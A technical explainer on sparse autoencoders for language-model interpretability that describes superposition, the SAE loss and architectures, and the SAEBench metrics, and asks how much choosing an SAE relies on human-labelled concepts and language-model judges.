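# Human concepts in the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

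## What is chosen when a sparse autoencoder is built, and what it would mean to choose without human concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can study one at a time. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained model computes its outputs. Their training is unsupervised, meaning it uses no labeled examples, but builders must still decide how sparse and how wide to make an SAE and which design to use. They often decide by testing whether the SAE picks out concepts that people have already named, or whether a person or a language model can describe its parts in words. Through these choices, an SAE may depend on human concepts even though its training is unsupervised.

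### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Studying an activation one number at a time mostly fails in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe polysemanticity as an obstacle to any concise account of what happens inside a network.

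One proposed cause is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, defines it as the idea that a layer of dimension n may represent many more than n features. A feature is a direction in activation space that the model itself uses. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). Features that are only almost perpendicular interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference is low if few features are active at once.

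Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that were given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller case that can be worked out by hand. Two features are each on independently with probability p, and a single number stores the first minus the second. A positive number is read as the first being on, and a negative number as the second being on. This reading fails only when both are on, which happens with probability p². It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. A linear reading recovers at most half,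 however rare the features are. This is part of the reason an SAE needs a nonlinear step.

This picture does not require features to be understandable to people. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as human-understandable properties of the input, but rejected this because if AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first. They instead defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They also said it was very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks.

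### The autoencoder and its loss

If superposition holds, an activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock, and the task is to recover the stock from the activations alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, write the standard version as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

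$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of weights W_E and adds a list of offsets b_E, which gives m numbers. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, h, holds the strengths of the SAE's m latents. m is the SAE's width, which is normally much larger than n. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of the decoder matrix W_D. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, then adds up the results and the offsets b_D to give x̂, the reconstruction.

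Training minimizes the loss 𝓛. Its first term is the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty, λ‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths and λ is a weight that the builder sets. Builders also hold every column of W_D to a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making h any sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match.

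The penalty is needed because infinitely many lists of m strengths can produce the same n numbers when m is larger than n. Bricken and colleagues note that the right list can be recovered only because it is sparse, which is the insight behind compressed sensing. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

One latent in their main run was active on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. No one had labelled any text as Arabic for the training. The loss depends only on the activation, the SAE's weights and λ, so it uses no labels. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a more general loss for newer designs. This loss allows other sparsity penalties and adds an optional term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive, but it does not use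 labels either.

### Sparsity, width and architecture

Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of latents active per token. The builder controls it through λ or, in some designs, by fixing the number of active latents, k. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 from 20 to 1,000, although most earlier work had stayed between 20 and 200.

Builders are also free to choose an SAE's width, which is its number of latents, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. Shi and colleagues stress that these are different quantities. They cite an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were ever active. They also cite a warning from the Gemma Scope team, which made a public collection of SAEs, that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

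Architecture covers the encoder, the rule that decides which latents are active, and the form of the loss. Six designs recur in the literature:

- ReLU is the original design, with the equations above.
- TopK keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens, so that k holds on average and a single token can use more latents or fewer.
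- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which it stays at zero, and penalises the number of active latents rather than their summed strength.
- Gated uses one path to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength, and penalises only the path that decides.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, each of which must rebuild the activation by itself, so that general latents tend to settle in the smallest group.

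These designs do contain human assumptions. Shi and colleagues call the nesting in Matryoshka a hierarchy prior that researchers impose, and requiring sparsity is also a guess about how models store information. But an assumption that features form a hierarchy is not a concept such as "nurse" or "begins with S", so someone can choose an SAE without using human concepts and still rely on many human assumptions.

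### Training one SAE and choosing among many

Training sets the weights once the builder has fixed λ or k, the width and the architecture, but it cannot settle those choices. For any given SAE, the loss can only rise as λ rises, so a builder who picked λ by the lowest loss would always pick zero and lose the sparsity. A wider SAE can copy a narrower one by leaving its extra latents silent, so the lowest attainable loss never gives a reason to prefer the narrower one. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an SAE of infinite width with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly, in effect by keeping one latent for each, without explaining anything about the model.

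So builders train many SAEs and compare them by other scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200, across seven architectures and widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They say their benchmark can be used to tune training settings and select the best SAE for a task. Evaluation metrics can therefore bring human concepts into the choice of an SAE, even though its training used none.

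Human concepts already influenced these choices in 2023. Bricken and colleagues first tried a criterion that needed no human labels, under which the best SAE minimised the total information of the autoencoder and the data together. They dropped it because it did not generally track either sparsity or their own sense of which latents were interpretable. Some SAEs with hundreds of latents active per token scored better on it than much sparser ones. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, counted how many were live and how often they were active, measured reconstruction error, and used toy models with known answers.

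### Three kinds of metric

The metrics differ in what they need from people.

| Kind of metric | What it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Label-based | Examples that people have sorted by a concept chosen in advance | Sparse probing, first-letter absorption |
| Judge-based | A person or a language model that describes, predicts or groups a latent's activations | Manual inspection, automated interpretability |
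| Label-free | The activations, the SAE and the model's own predictions | L0, reconstruction error, loss recovered |

Sparse probing tests whether a labelled concept can be predicted from only the few most relevant latents. Absorption is a fault in which a general latent, such as one for words that begin with S, fails to activate in some cases where it should because a more specific latent activates instead. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses the description to predict where the latent is active.

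Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation:

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each H is the model's average error at predicting the next token. H_orig is the error with the original activation, H* with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction left the error unchanged, and a score of 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than setting the activation to zero. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that the two versions of the score are not comparable.

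Other authors divide the metrics differently. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a common split between structural metrics, such as reconstruction error and the recovery of known features, and functional metrics, which concern meaning and practical use. That split would group a probe for a labelled concept with a language model's rating. Karvonen and colleagues separate supervised from unsupervised metrics and count automated interpretability as unsupervised because it needs no labelled data. This is correct about labels, but automated interpretability still depends on human concepts, because the language model describes a latent using concepts it learned mostly from human writing.

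### A test for dependence, and three claims to keep apart

A builder can test whether a choice depends on human concepts by changing the concept list or the judge and seeing whether the preferred SAE changes. Suppose a builder compares an SAE with an L0 of 50 and one with an L0 of 150 by probing for professions, and the sparser one wins. If the denser one wins when the builder probes for programming languages instead, the choice of sparsity depended on the list. If the sparser one won with every list tried, the builder could stop worrying about any particular list, but all the lists would still be human ones, and the result could depend on something that human concepts have in common. The builder could check for that only by seeing whether the result agrees with label-free scores or with tests where the right features are known.

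People who call SAEs unsupervised may have any of these claims in mind:

- The loss uses no labels.
- The selection of the SAE uses no labels.
- The features that come out are independent of human categories.

The claim about the loss is true of all six architectures, as their equations show, but it does not apply to the choice among trained SAEs. A builder can train 200 SAEs without labels and then use labels to pick the one that best separates nurses from professors.

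Choosing an SAE without labels also does not make its features independent of human categories. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so an SAE chosen by reconstruction error alone may well contain a latent for Arabic script. The latent that Bricken and colleagues studied matched that category only loosely, with a correlation of 0.74 between its activity and their measure of Arabic script. In a sample of texts, it missed five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places, so the SAE had divided Arabic differently from the human category.

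Using human labels to select an SAE also does not mean that every latent in it matches a human category. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their label-based metrics examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. The other latents result from whichever settings scored best on that fraction.

### Why the dependence matters

Many people hope that SAEs will find features that nobody has named. Choosing settings only by how well they recover named features could make this less likely. Settings that recover known features well may also recover unknown ones well, but that assumption needs evidence.

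Another reason to choose without human concepts comes from proposals to build AI systems that have no models of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urge more work on safe systems without models of human preferences or human thinking. They argue mainly that human models make audits less informative. If a system has learned what people approve of, people's approval of a design is weaker evidence that the design is good, much as a high score means less from a student who practised on past exam papers. They name theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as possible tasks for a system without human models. Someone inspecting such a system with an SAE would have little use for lists of professions or sentiments and would need another basis for choosing the sparsity and width.

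The audit argument also applies to SAEs themselves. If builders pick an SAE because its latents are easy to describe, then easy descriptions are weaker evidence that it has found the model's own features. How much weaker depends on where the pressure towards describable latents acts. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that pressure inside a system's own optimisation is much worse than pressure from people who inspect results, reject some and try again. Selecting SAEs applies the second kind of pressure. A single choice among 200 finished SAEs can convey at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, of human judgement, which is very little compared with the millions of weights learned in training. But those few bits can determine the sparsity, which affects every latent, and researchers have repeated the selection over years of work on new architectures.

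Kumar and Garrabrant also doubt that anyone can remove human information completely. They note that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who designed it.

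## Metrics that test for concepts chosen in advance

SAEBench, a benchmark of eight metrics by Karvonen and colleagues, is a good place to see which human concepts SAE builders use to compare SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs, though he is also a co-author of SAEBench.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs had reported little more than how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. They consider a good result on this measure necessary but not sufficient. Researchers optimise SAEs for sparsity and reconstruction because nobody can label a language model's own features, but a small gain in reconstruction may not make an SAE any more useful for interpreting the model. An SAE can also become sparser through absorption, which makes its latents harder to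 understand. Karvonen and colleagues therefore argue for measuring four properties that practitioners care about: whether single latents match meaningful concepts, whether people can understand the latents, whether the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and whether separate concepts have separate latents.

Only the reconstruction score does without human concepts.

| Metric | What people supply | Class |
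|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, reported alongside L0 | Nothing beyond ordinary text | Label-free |
| Automated interpretability | A language model that describes 1,000 latents and predicts when they are active | Judge-based |
| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no labels for profession, product category, sentiment, language, programming language and news topic | Label-based |
| Absorption | The first letter of each token | Label-based |
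| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Gender paired with profession, and sentiment paired with product category | Label-based |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Five professions and five product categories | Label-based |
| RAVEL | Three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates | Label-based |
| Unlearning | Text and exam questions on dangerous biology, with ordinary text and four other exam subjects as a contrast | Label-based |

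### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to single neurons in 2023. A year later Gao and colleagues, who proposed the TopK design, applied it to SAEs with 61 yes-or-no datasets and called the results "quite noisy". SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks, which Karvonen and colleagues drew from five datasets:

- Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies, for the person's profession
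- Amazon Reviews, for the product category and whether the review is positive
- Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, for the language
- GitHub code, for the programming language
- AG News, for the topic of the article

For a task such as "is this text in French?", the test has five steps:

1. Take 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, some in French and some in other languages, and cut each to 128 tokens.
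2. Run the model and the SAE on every text, and average each latent's strength over the tokens of the text.
3. For each latent, compare its average on the French texts with its average on the others, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input a weight, to predict "French" from those k latents.
5. Report its accuracy on the test texts.

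Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5 and concentrate on k = 1. With one latent, the classifier counts a text as French if the latent's average strength is above a certain value. An SAE therefore does well if it has one latent whose strength separates French from the other languages in the set. On the model Gemma-2-2B, the same kind of probe on coordinates of the raw activation reached an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did better.

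Choosing k involves an assumption about how many latents should represent a concept. Karvonen and colleagues say that one latent per concept is ideal for human readers, but that a model may spread a concept over several latents. In Chanin's example, a model might represent the concept "is the letter L" as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter.

Suppose half of the positive examples have a capital L, half have a lower-case one, and there are as many negative examples as positive ones. An SAE that recovered both of the model's features exactly would have no single latent for the whole concept. Its best latent would miss half of the positive examples, so its accuracy at k = 1 would be 75%. An SAE that wrongly merged the two features would score 100%. At k = 2, both SAEs would score 100%. So at k = 1, an SAE can score lower for matching the model's features when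 they differ from the human category.

### The 113 tasks of sae-probes

After publication, SAEBench gained a second version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested whether classifiers that read SAE latents beat ordinary classifiers that read raw activations, and found no consistent advantage. Their method differs slightly from the one above in that they used only the last token's latents, instead of an average over the text, and scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the SAEBench version, as Chanin describes it, the classifier has a penalty that pushes its weights towards zero, and the program chooses the penalty's size by trying several values on held-out training data.

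The list is much more varied than SAEBench's first one. It covers whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician, whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence implies another, whether a message is spam, and whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Twenty-one of the tasks test for a two-word phrase such as "living room" or "blood pressure". Nine are about places in the United States: three New York boroughs, three states and three time zones. Seven come from datasets that SAEBench used.

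Kantamneni and colleagues selected these tasks rather than sampling them at random. They had originally collected the datasets for other purposes, and they discarded some and included some that they expected to be hard. Using more datasets reduces the influence of any single one, but the tasks still cover only things that someone had already labeled.

The paper also reports cases in which a latent matched the labels but not the concept, or the concept but not the labels. One task was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single latent scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts ended in a space more often. An SAE would therefore get credit on this task for a latent that doesn't represent who wrote the text.

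Another latent scored 0.99 at detecting "living room" in English sentences but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. The English task could not distinguish a latent for the room from a latent for the English phrase.

The grammaticality labels were doubtful. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on whether 1,000 sentences from the dataset were grammatical, and the majority vote differed from the labels on 25% of them. On those sentences, one latent matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary classifier did. If the vote was right, scoring against the original labels counted some of this latent's correct classifications as errors.

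### First letters and the absorption score

Karvonen and colleagues use the first letters of tokens to test for absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a more general one in some cases. These labels are exact and free because a program can read them from the spelling, but they are still human concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues start with the model alone. They take every token in its vocabulary that consists only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and set aside a fifth for testing. They train one logistic probe per letter on the rest to predict from the model's activation whether a token begins with that letter. The weights of the probe for S give a direction p, which they treat as the true direction of "begins with S".

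They then use sparse probing to find the SAE's main latents for the letter. The best single latent always counts as a main latent. A second counts too if adding it raises the F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03. They keep adding latents by the same rule, up to a total of ten. This allows for SAEs that split a letter across several latents, such as one for capitals and one for lower case.

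Finally, for each test token that the probe classifies correctly, they work out how much the main latents and the other latents contribute in the direction p:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here a_i is the strength of latent i, d_i is its direction, and d_i · p measures how far d_i points along p. S_main is the set of main latents, and S_abs is the set of other latents with a positive contribution. Suppose the latent for "begins with S" contributes 1 on the token "short", and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3. The absorption is then 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If the main latents account for the activation's whole component along p, the token scores 0. The result for the SAE is the average over all tokens, and SAEBench reports 1 minus this average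 so that higher is better.

Treating the probe's direction as the ground truth is a strong assumption. An accurate probe shows that the first letter can be read from the activation with a weighted sum, but not that the model stores the letter as one feature or uses it. An older version of the metric, by Chanin and colleagues in 2024, checked for use by measuring whether removing the absorbing latent changed the model's performance on a spelling task. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this check because it works only in the early and middle layers, before the model has moved the information to another token. The metric now works at every layer, but it no longer measures whether the absorbing latent affects what the model does.

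Human judgement also affected the formula, although the metric runs without a judge. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues put on the benchmark's website in December 2024, another latent counted as absorbing only if it supplied at least 40% of the activation's component in the direction p. When they inspected latents by hand, they found that the main latent was often weakly active rather than inactive, and that several other latents supplied the rest of the component. They then lowered the threshold to zero.

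### Removing one concept and leaving another

Sparse probing only shows that a latent and a label are correlated, whereas SCR and TPP remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both metrics by adapting SHIFT, a method in which a person looks through the latents that influence a classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to its task.

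SCR starts with a classifier that its makers have deliberately biased. From Bias in Bios they take only male professors and female nurses and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. It can use profession, gender or both. They then look for the SAE's gender latents by training a separate probe on gender and giving each latent a score:

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

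The first factor measures how far the latent's direction d agrees with the probe's weights P. The second is the difference between the latent's average strength on the texts of one gender and on those of the other. They set the latents with the largest scores to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. The SAE's score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

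$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy at predicting profession before the removal, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. In 2024 experiments on a small model, Pythia-70M, the biased classifier was 77% accurate on gender and 72% accurate on profession. After the best removal that any SAE allowed, its accuracy on gender fell to 52%, close to guessing, and its accuracy on profession rose to 91%. If a classifier trained directly on profession had reached 95%, the score would have been (0.91 − 0.72)/(0.95 − 0.72), or about 0.83.

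SAEBench uses four pairs of professions: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher. It also uses four pairs of Amazon categories, such as books against CDs and vinyl, or pet supplies against office products, with review sentiment as the unwanted signal. People decide which signal is unwanted. On the larger model Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifier relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task in 2024 and removed profession to predict gender better.

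For SCR, SAEBench uses only class pairs for which the biased classifier reached an accuracy of at least 0.6 on both labels, since otherwise there is too little bias to remove. At first, a language model filtered the latents in place of SHIFT's human inspector. Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81. SAEBench leaves the filter out, so SCR now needs labels but no judge.

TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. Its classes are five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon categories (toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific, musical instruments, and electronics). For each class, the metric's authors train a probe, find the latents that contribute most to it, and remove them. The score is the damage to that class's own probe minus the average damage to the others:

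$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

A_j is the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_{i,j} is its accuracy after the latents for class i are removed. Karvonen and colleagues print the subtractions in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative. The version here follows Chanin's description. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.05 on average, the difference is 0.25.

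A high score therefore requires the SAE to keep these five professions apart. Suppose a model has a single feature for professions that need a licence, and the SAE finds it. Removing that latent would probably make the probes for architects, attorneys and dentists all less accurate, and the TPP score would fall even though the SAE had found a real feature of the model. Karvonen and colleagues conceded in 2024 that SCR and TPP rest on "subjective hypotheses about what SAEs should learn", which may not reflect how the model represents concepts.

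### Changing what the model says

In RAVEL and in the unlearning test, researchers change latents and then look at the language model's answers. RAVEL tests whether they can change one fact the model gives about something without changing the others. The usual example is making the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

Karvonen and colleagues run the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". They train a mask, a set of yes-or-no switches for the latents, to select which latent strengths to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They then decode the altered latents, put the result back into the model, and have it complete prompts about Paris. The cause score is how often the intended attribute changes, the isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. A method that learns its own directions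 from the labels instead of using an SAE scored 0.87, which gives an idea of what is achievable.

The original RAVEL dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. SAEBench uses only cities (their country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (their country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model's answers are most accurate. This avoids penalizing an SAE for the model's own factual errors, but it also limits the test to facts that the model reliably gets right.

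The unlearning test uses WMDP-bio, a collection of text and multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that are often active on the WMDP-bio text but rarely on ordinary Wikipedia text. They take the top 10 or 20 and set each one to a large negative value whenever it becomes active. The model should then fail the biology questions but still answer questions on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing correctly. They try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discard any that reduce accuracy on the other subjects below 99%, and report the lowest remaining biology accuracy. They chose biology partly because it is an obvious thing to remove, and partly because WMDP-bio was the only existing unlearning test set on which Gemma-2-2B did well enough.

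### How many latents the tests cover

The widest SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained have 65,536 latents. With k = 1, each probing task uses one latent, so the 35 tasks use at most 35 of them:

$$\frac{35}{65{,}536} \approx 0.05\% \qquad\qquad \frac{113}{65{,}536} \approx 0.17\%$$

The second figure is for sae-probes. Both are upper limits, because two tasks may select the same latent. With k = 5, they rise to about 0.27% and 0.86%. TPP removes 20 latents for each of ten classes, so at most 200 in total, or about 0.31%. RAVEL and the absorption metric have no such limit, since RAVEL's mask can select any latent and any latent can contribute to a letter's direction. But RAVEL measures a latent only by its effect on six attributes, and the absorption metric only by its contribution to the directions for 26 letters.

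If someone replaced the other 65,501 latents with ones that are active at random, the sparse probing score would stay exactly the same, as long as no replacement had a larger difference in average strength on any of the 35 tasks than the latent selected for that task. Loss recovered would fall, because the reconstruction would be ruined. But we cannot tell from loss recovered whether the latents of an intact SAE correspond to anything in the model.

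A latent that matches no listed concept therefore has almost no influence on these scores, whether it represents a human concept missing from the list, a feature nobody has a name for, or nothing at all. For example, the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied matches no listed concept, because the European Parliament does not publish its proceedings in Arabic and none of the 113 later tasks tests for Arabic.

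Suppose a builder has to choose between two SAEs of the same width and sparsity. One recovers thousands of unnamed features but splits French across three latents, while the other misses those features but has a single latent for French. The second SAE would probably score higher on the French task at k = 1.

### Whether the listed concepts can stand for the rest

Karvonen and colleagues have a good defence of their approach, which is that many uses of SAEs involve human concepts from the start. For example, someone who wants to stop a hiring classifier from using gender needs gender latents, and SCR measures something very close to that task. Karvonen and colleagues say most of their tasks have this kind of practical relevance, and that sparse probing and absorption are diagnostic.

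SAE training uses no labels, so a latent that separates French from other languages is some evidence that the SAE has found structure in the model and not merely a convenient code for compressing activations. The researchers acknowledge that their label-based metrics can cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small subset of those in a language model.

The small percentages are not a decisive objection either. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can describe a country of millions if the pollsters choose them at random, and 35 concepts could likewise be enough to compare SAEs if they were a random sample of the model's features. Nobody can draw such a sample, because nobody has a list of the model's features. (The automated interpretability metric does pick its 1,000 latents at random, but it depends on a judge.) SAEBench's concepts are a sample of what people have labelled, so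 general conclusions from them hold only if the model's other features behave like the listed ones. For a builder, it could be enough that the SAE that does best on the listed concepts also does best on the others.

There is reason to doubt even this, because the probing tasks in SAEBench's first version mostly concern properties of a whole text, such as its language or topic. Averaging over 128 tokens favours latents that are active throughout the text, and a latent that responds to one rare construction would contribute little to the average. The listed concepts are also common in the test data, since every task needs thousands of examples and at least a fifth of them must be positive. The model also represents these concepts strongly, partly because the researchers filtered out those it didn't.

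Karvonen and colleagues found that the metrics that use labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on the small model Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, while the reconstruction results were similar. Their explanation is that the metrics rely on the model having solid representations of spelling, professions and demographics, which a small model probably lacks. If so, the same list of concepts can be a reasonable test for one model and a poor one for another.

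The doubt is probably greatest for width. A wider SAE has room for rarer features, but finding them doesn't raise its score on a list of common concepts, and its score at k = 1 falls if it splits a listed concept between several latents. For architecture, how much weight a builder should give the absorption score depends on how many of the model's features form strict hierarchies, as first letters and tokens do. Every occurrence of the token "short" begins with S, and Karvonen and colleagues expect absorption wherever one concept implies another in this way. A test on 26 letters cannot measure how common such hierarchies are among the model's features.

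## Ratings of whether a latent can be described

A judge can rate a latent without the list of concepts that SAEBench's label-based metrics need. The judge, a person or a language model, can look at the texts that activate any latent, describe what they have in common, and test the description on new texts. The Arabic-script latent, which the probing tasks miss, could do well on this test. Ratings therefore seem to make the choice of an SAE less dependent on human concepts, but the judge still has to recognise a pattern and put it into words.

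### From reading latents to predicting them

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues inspected and rated latents by hand, which is too slow for SAEs with tens of thousands of latents. That same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron and had it write an explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to every token in a set of texts, a step called simulation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. It averaged 0.16 over the 400 neurons that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) re-examined.

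Simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a large model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed scores that take less compute. In detection, the judge predicts whether a text activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

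### The score in SAEBench

SAEBench uses a form of detection, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the test has six steps:

1. Pick 1,000 latents at random from those that are ever active, and record their activity on 2 million tokens of ordinary text.
2. For each latent, collect the sequences that activate it most, add others drawn with a probability proportional to their activation, and mark the tokens on which the latent is active.
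3. Have GPT-4o-mini write a description of the latent from these sequences.
4. Put together 14 test sequences without marks: ten random ones, two with the highest activation, and two drawn in proportion to activation.
5. In a separate call, give GPT-4o-mini the description and the shuffled sequences, and have it predict which of them activate the latent.
6. Report the accuracy of these predictions.

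Accuracy gives all 14 sequences the same weight, and ten of them are random. A judge who ignored the description and answered "none" every time would therefore score 10/14, or about 0.71. Chanin ran the test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents and got an average of 0.839. That sounds high, but most of it is available without any description:

$$\frac{0.839 - 0.714}{1 - 0.714} \approx 0.44$$

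The judge's score was 44% of the way from the empty answer's score to a perfect one. If the judge made no mistakes on the ten random sequences, it recognised fewer than two of the four active ones on average. An SAE that Chanin gave a random encoder scored 0.694, close to what the empty answer would score.

The high baseline also compresses real differences into a narrow range of scores. Chanin's four SAEs, from three families of models, scored between 0.82 and 0.87, or 37% to 54% of the way from the empty answer's score to a perfect one. The noise is small enough to detect such differences, since single runs on two SAEs need to differ by only about 0.016 to be told apart.

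The baseline can differ between SAEs and so affect their ranking. It is 0.71 only if none of the ten random sequences activates the latent. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 20, the average latent is active on 0.03% of tokens, and so in fewer than 1% of sequences of 21 tokens, the length that Chen gives for SAEBench's test. With an L0 of 640, it is active on about 1% of tokens and in up to 20% of sequences, so answering "none" could score as little as 0.57. A judge that leans towards "none" would give the denser SAE a lower score even if its latents were just as easy to describe.

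### Scores with other baselines

Many other tests use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active examples and the accuracy on inactive ones. A judge that always gives the same answer then scores 0.5. SAEBench's 0.839 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.72 if the judge made all its mistakes on active sequences, and about 0.89 if it made them all on random ones, so converting one score into the other requires knowing how many mistakes were of each kind.

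Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish and browse SAE latents, stores results from fuzzing tests. Chen examined 1,001 of these tests, on 500 random latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The language-model judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. This is almost the same as Chanin's number, but the baseline here is 0.5, so the average is 68% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

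Even 0.5 can be too low a baseline. In 91.3% of the activating examples, Neuronpedia's software had cropped the text so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. Chen tested the rule "answer yes if the middle token has a mark", which does not use the description, and it scored 0.979. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. When he assumed random positions for the marks on inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880, which is still above the judges' average.

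Chen found no sign that the judges themselves relied on the position of the mark, but only 16 examples for each judge could have revealed this. He recommends that researchers report each score next to the score of the best rule that does not use the description. SAEBench shows its sequences without marks, so the rule about the middle token cannot work there, but always answering "none" is an obvious rule to compare against.

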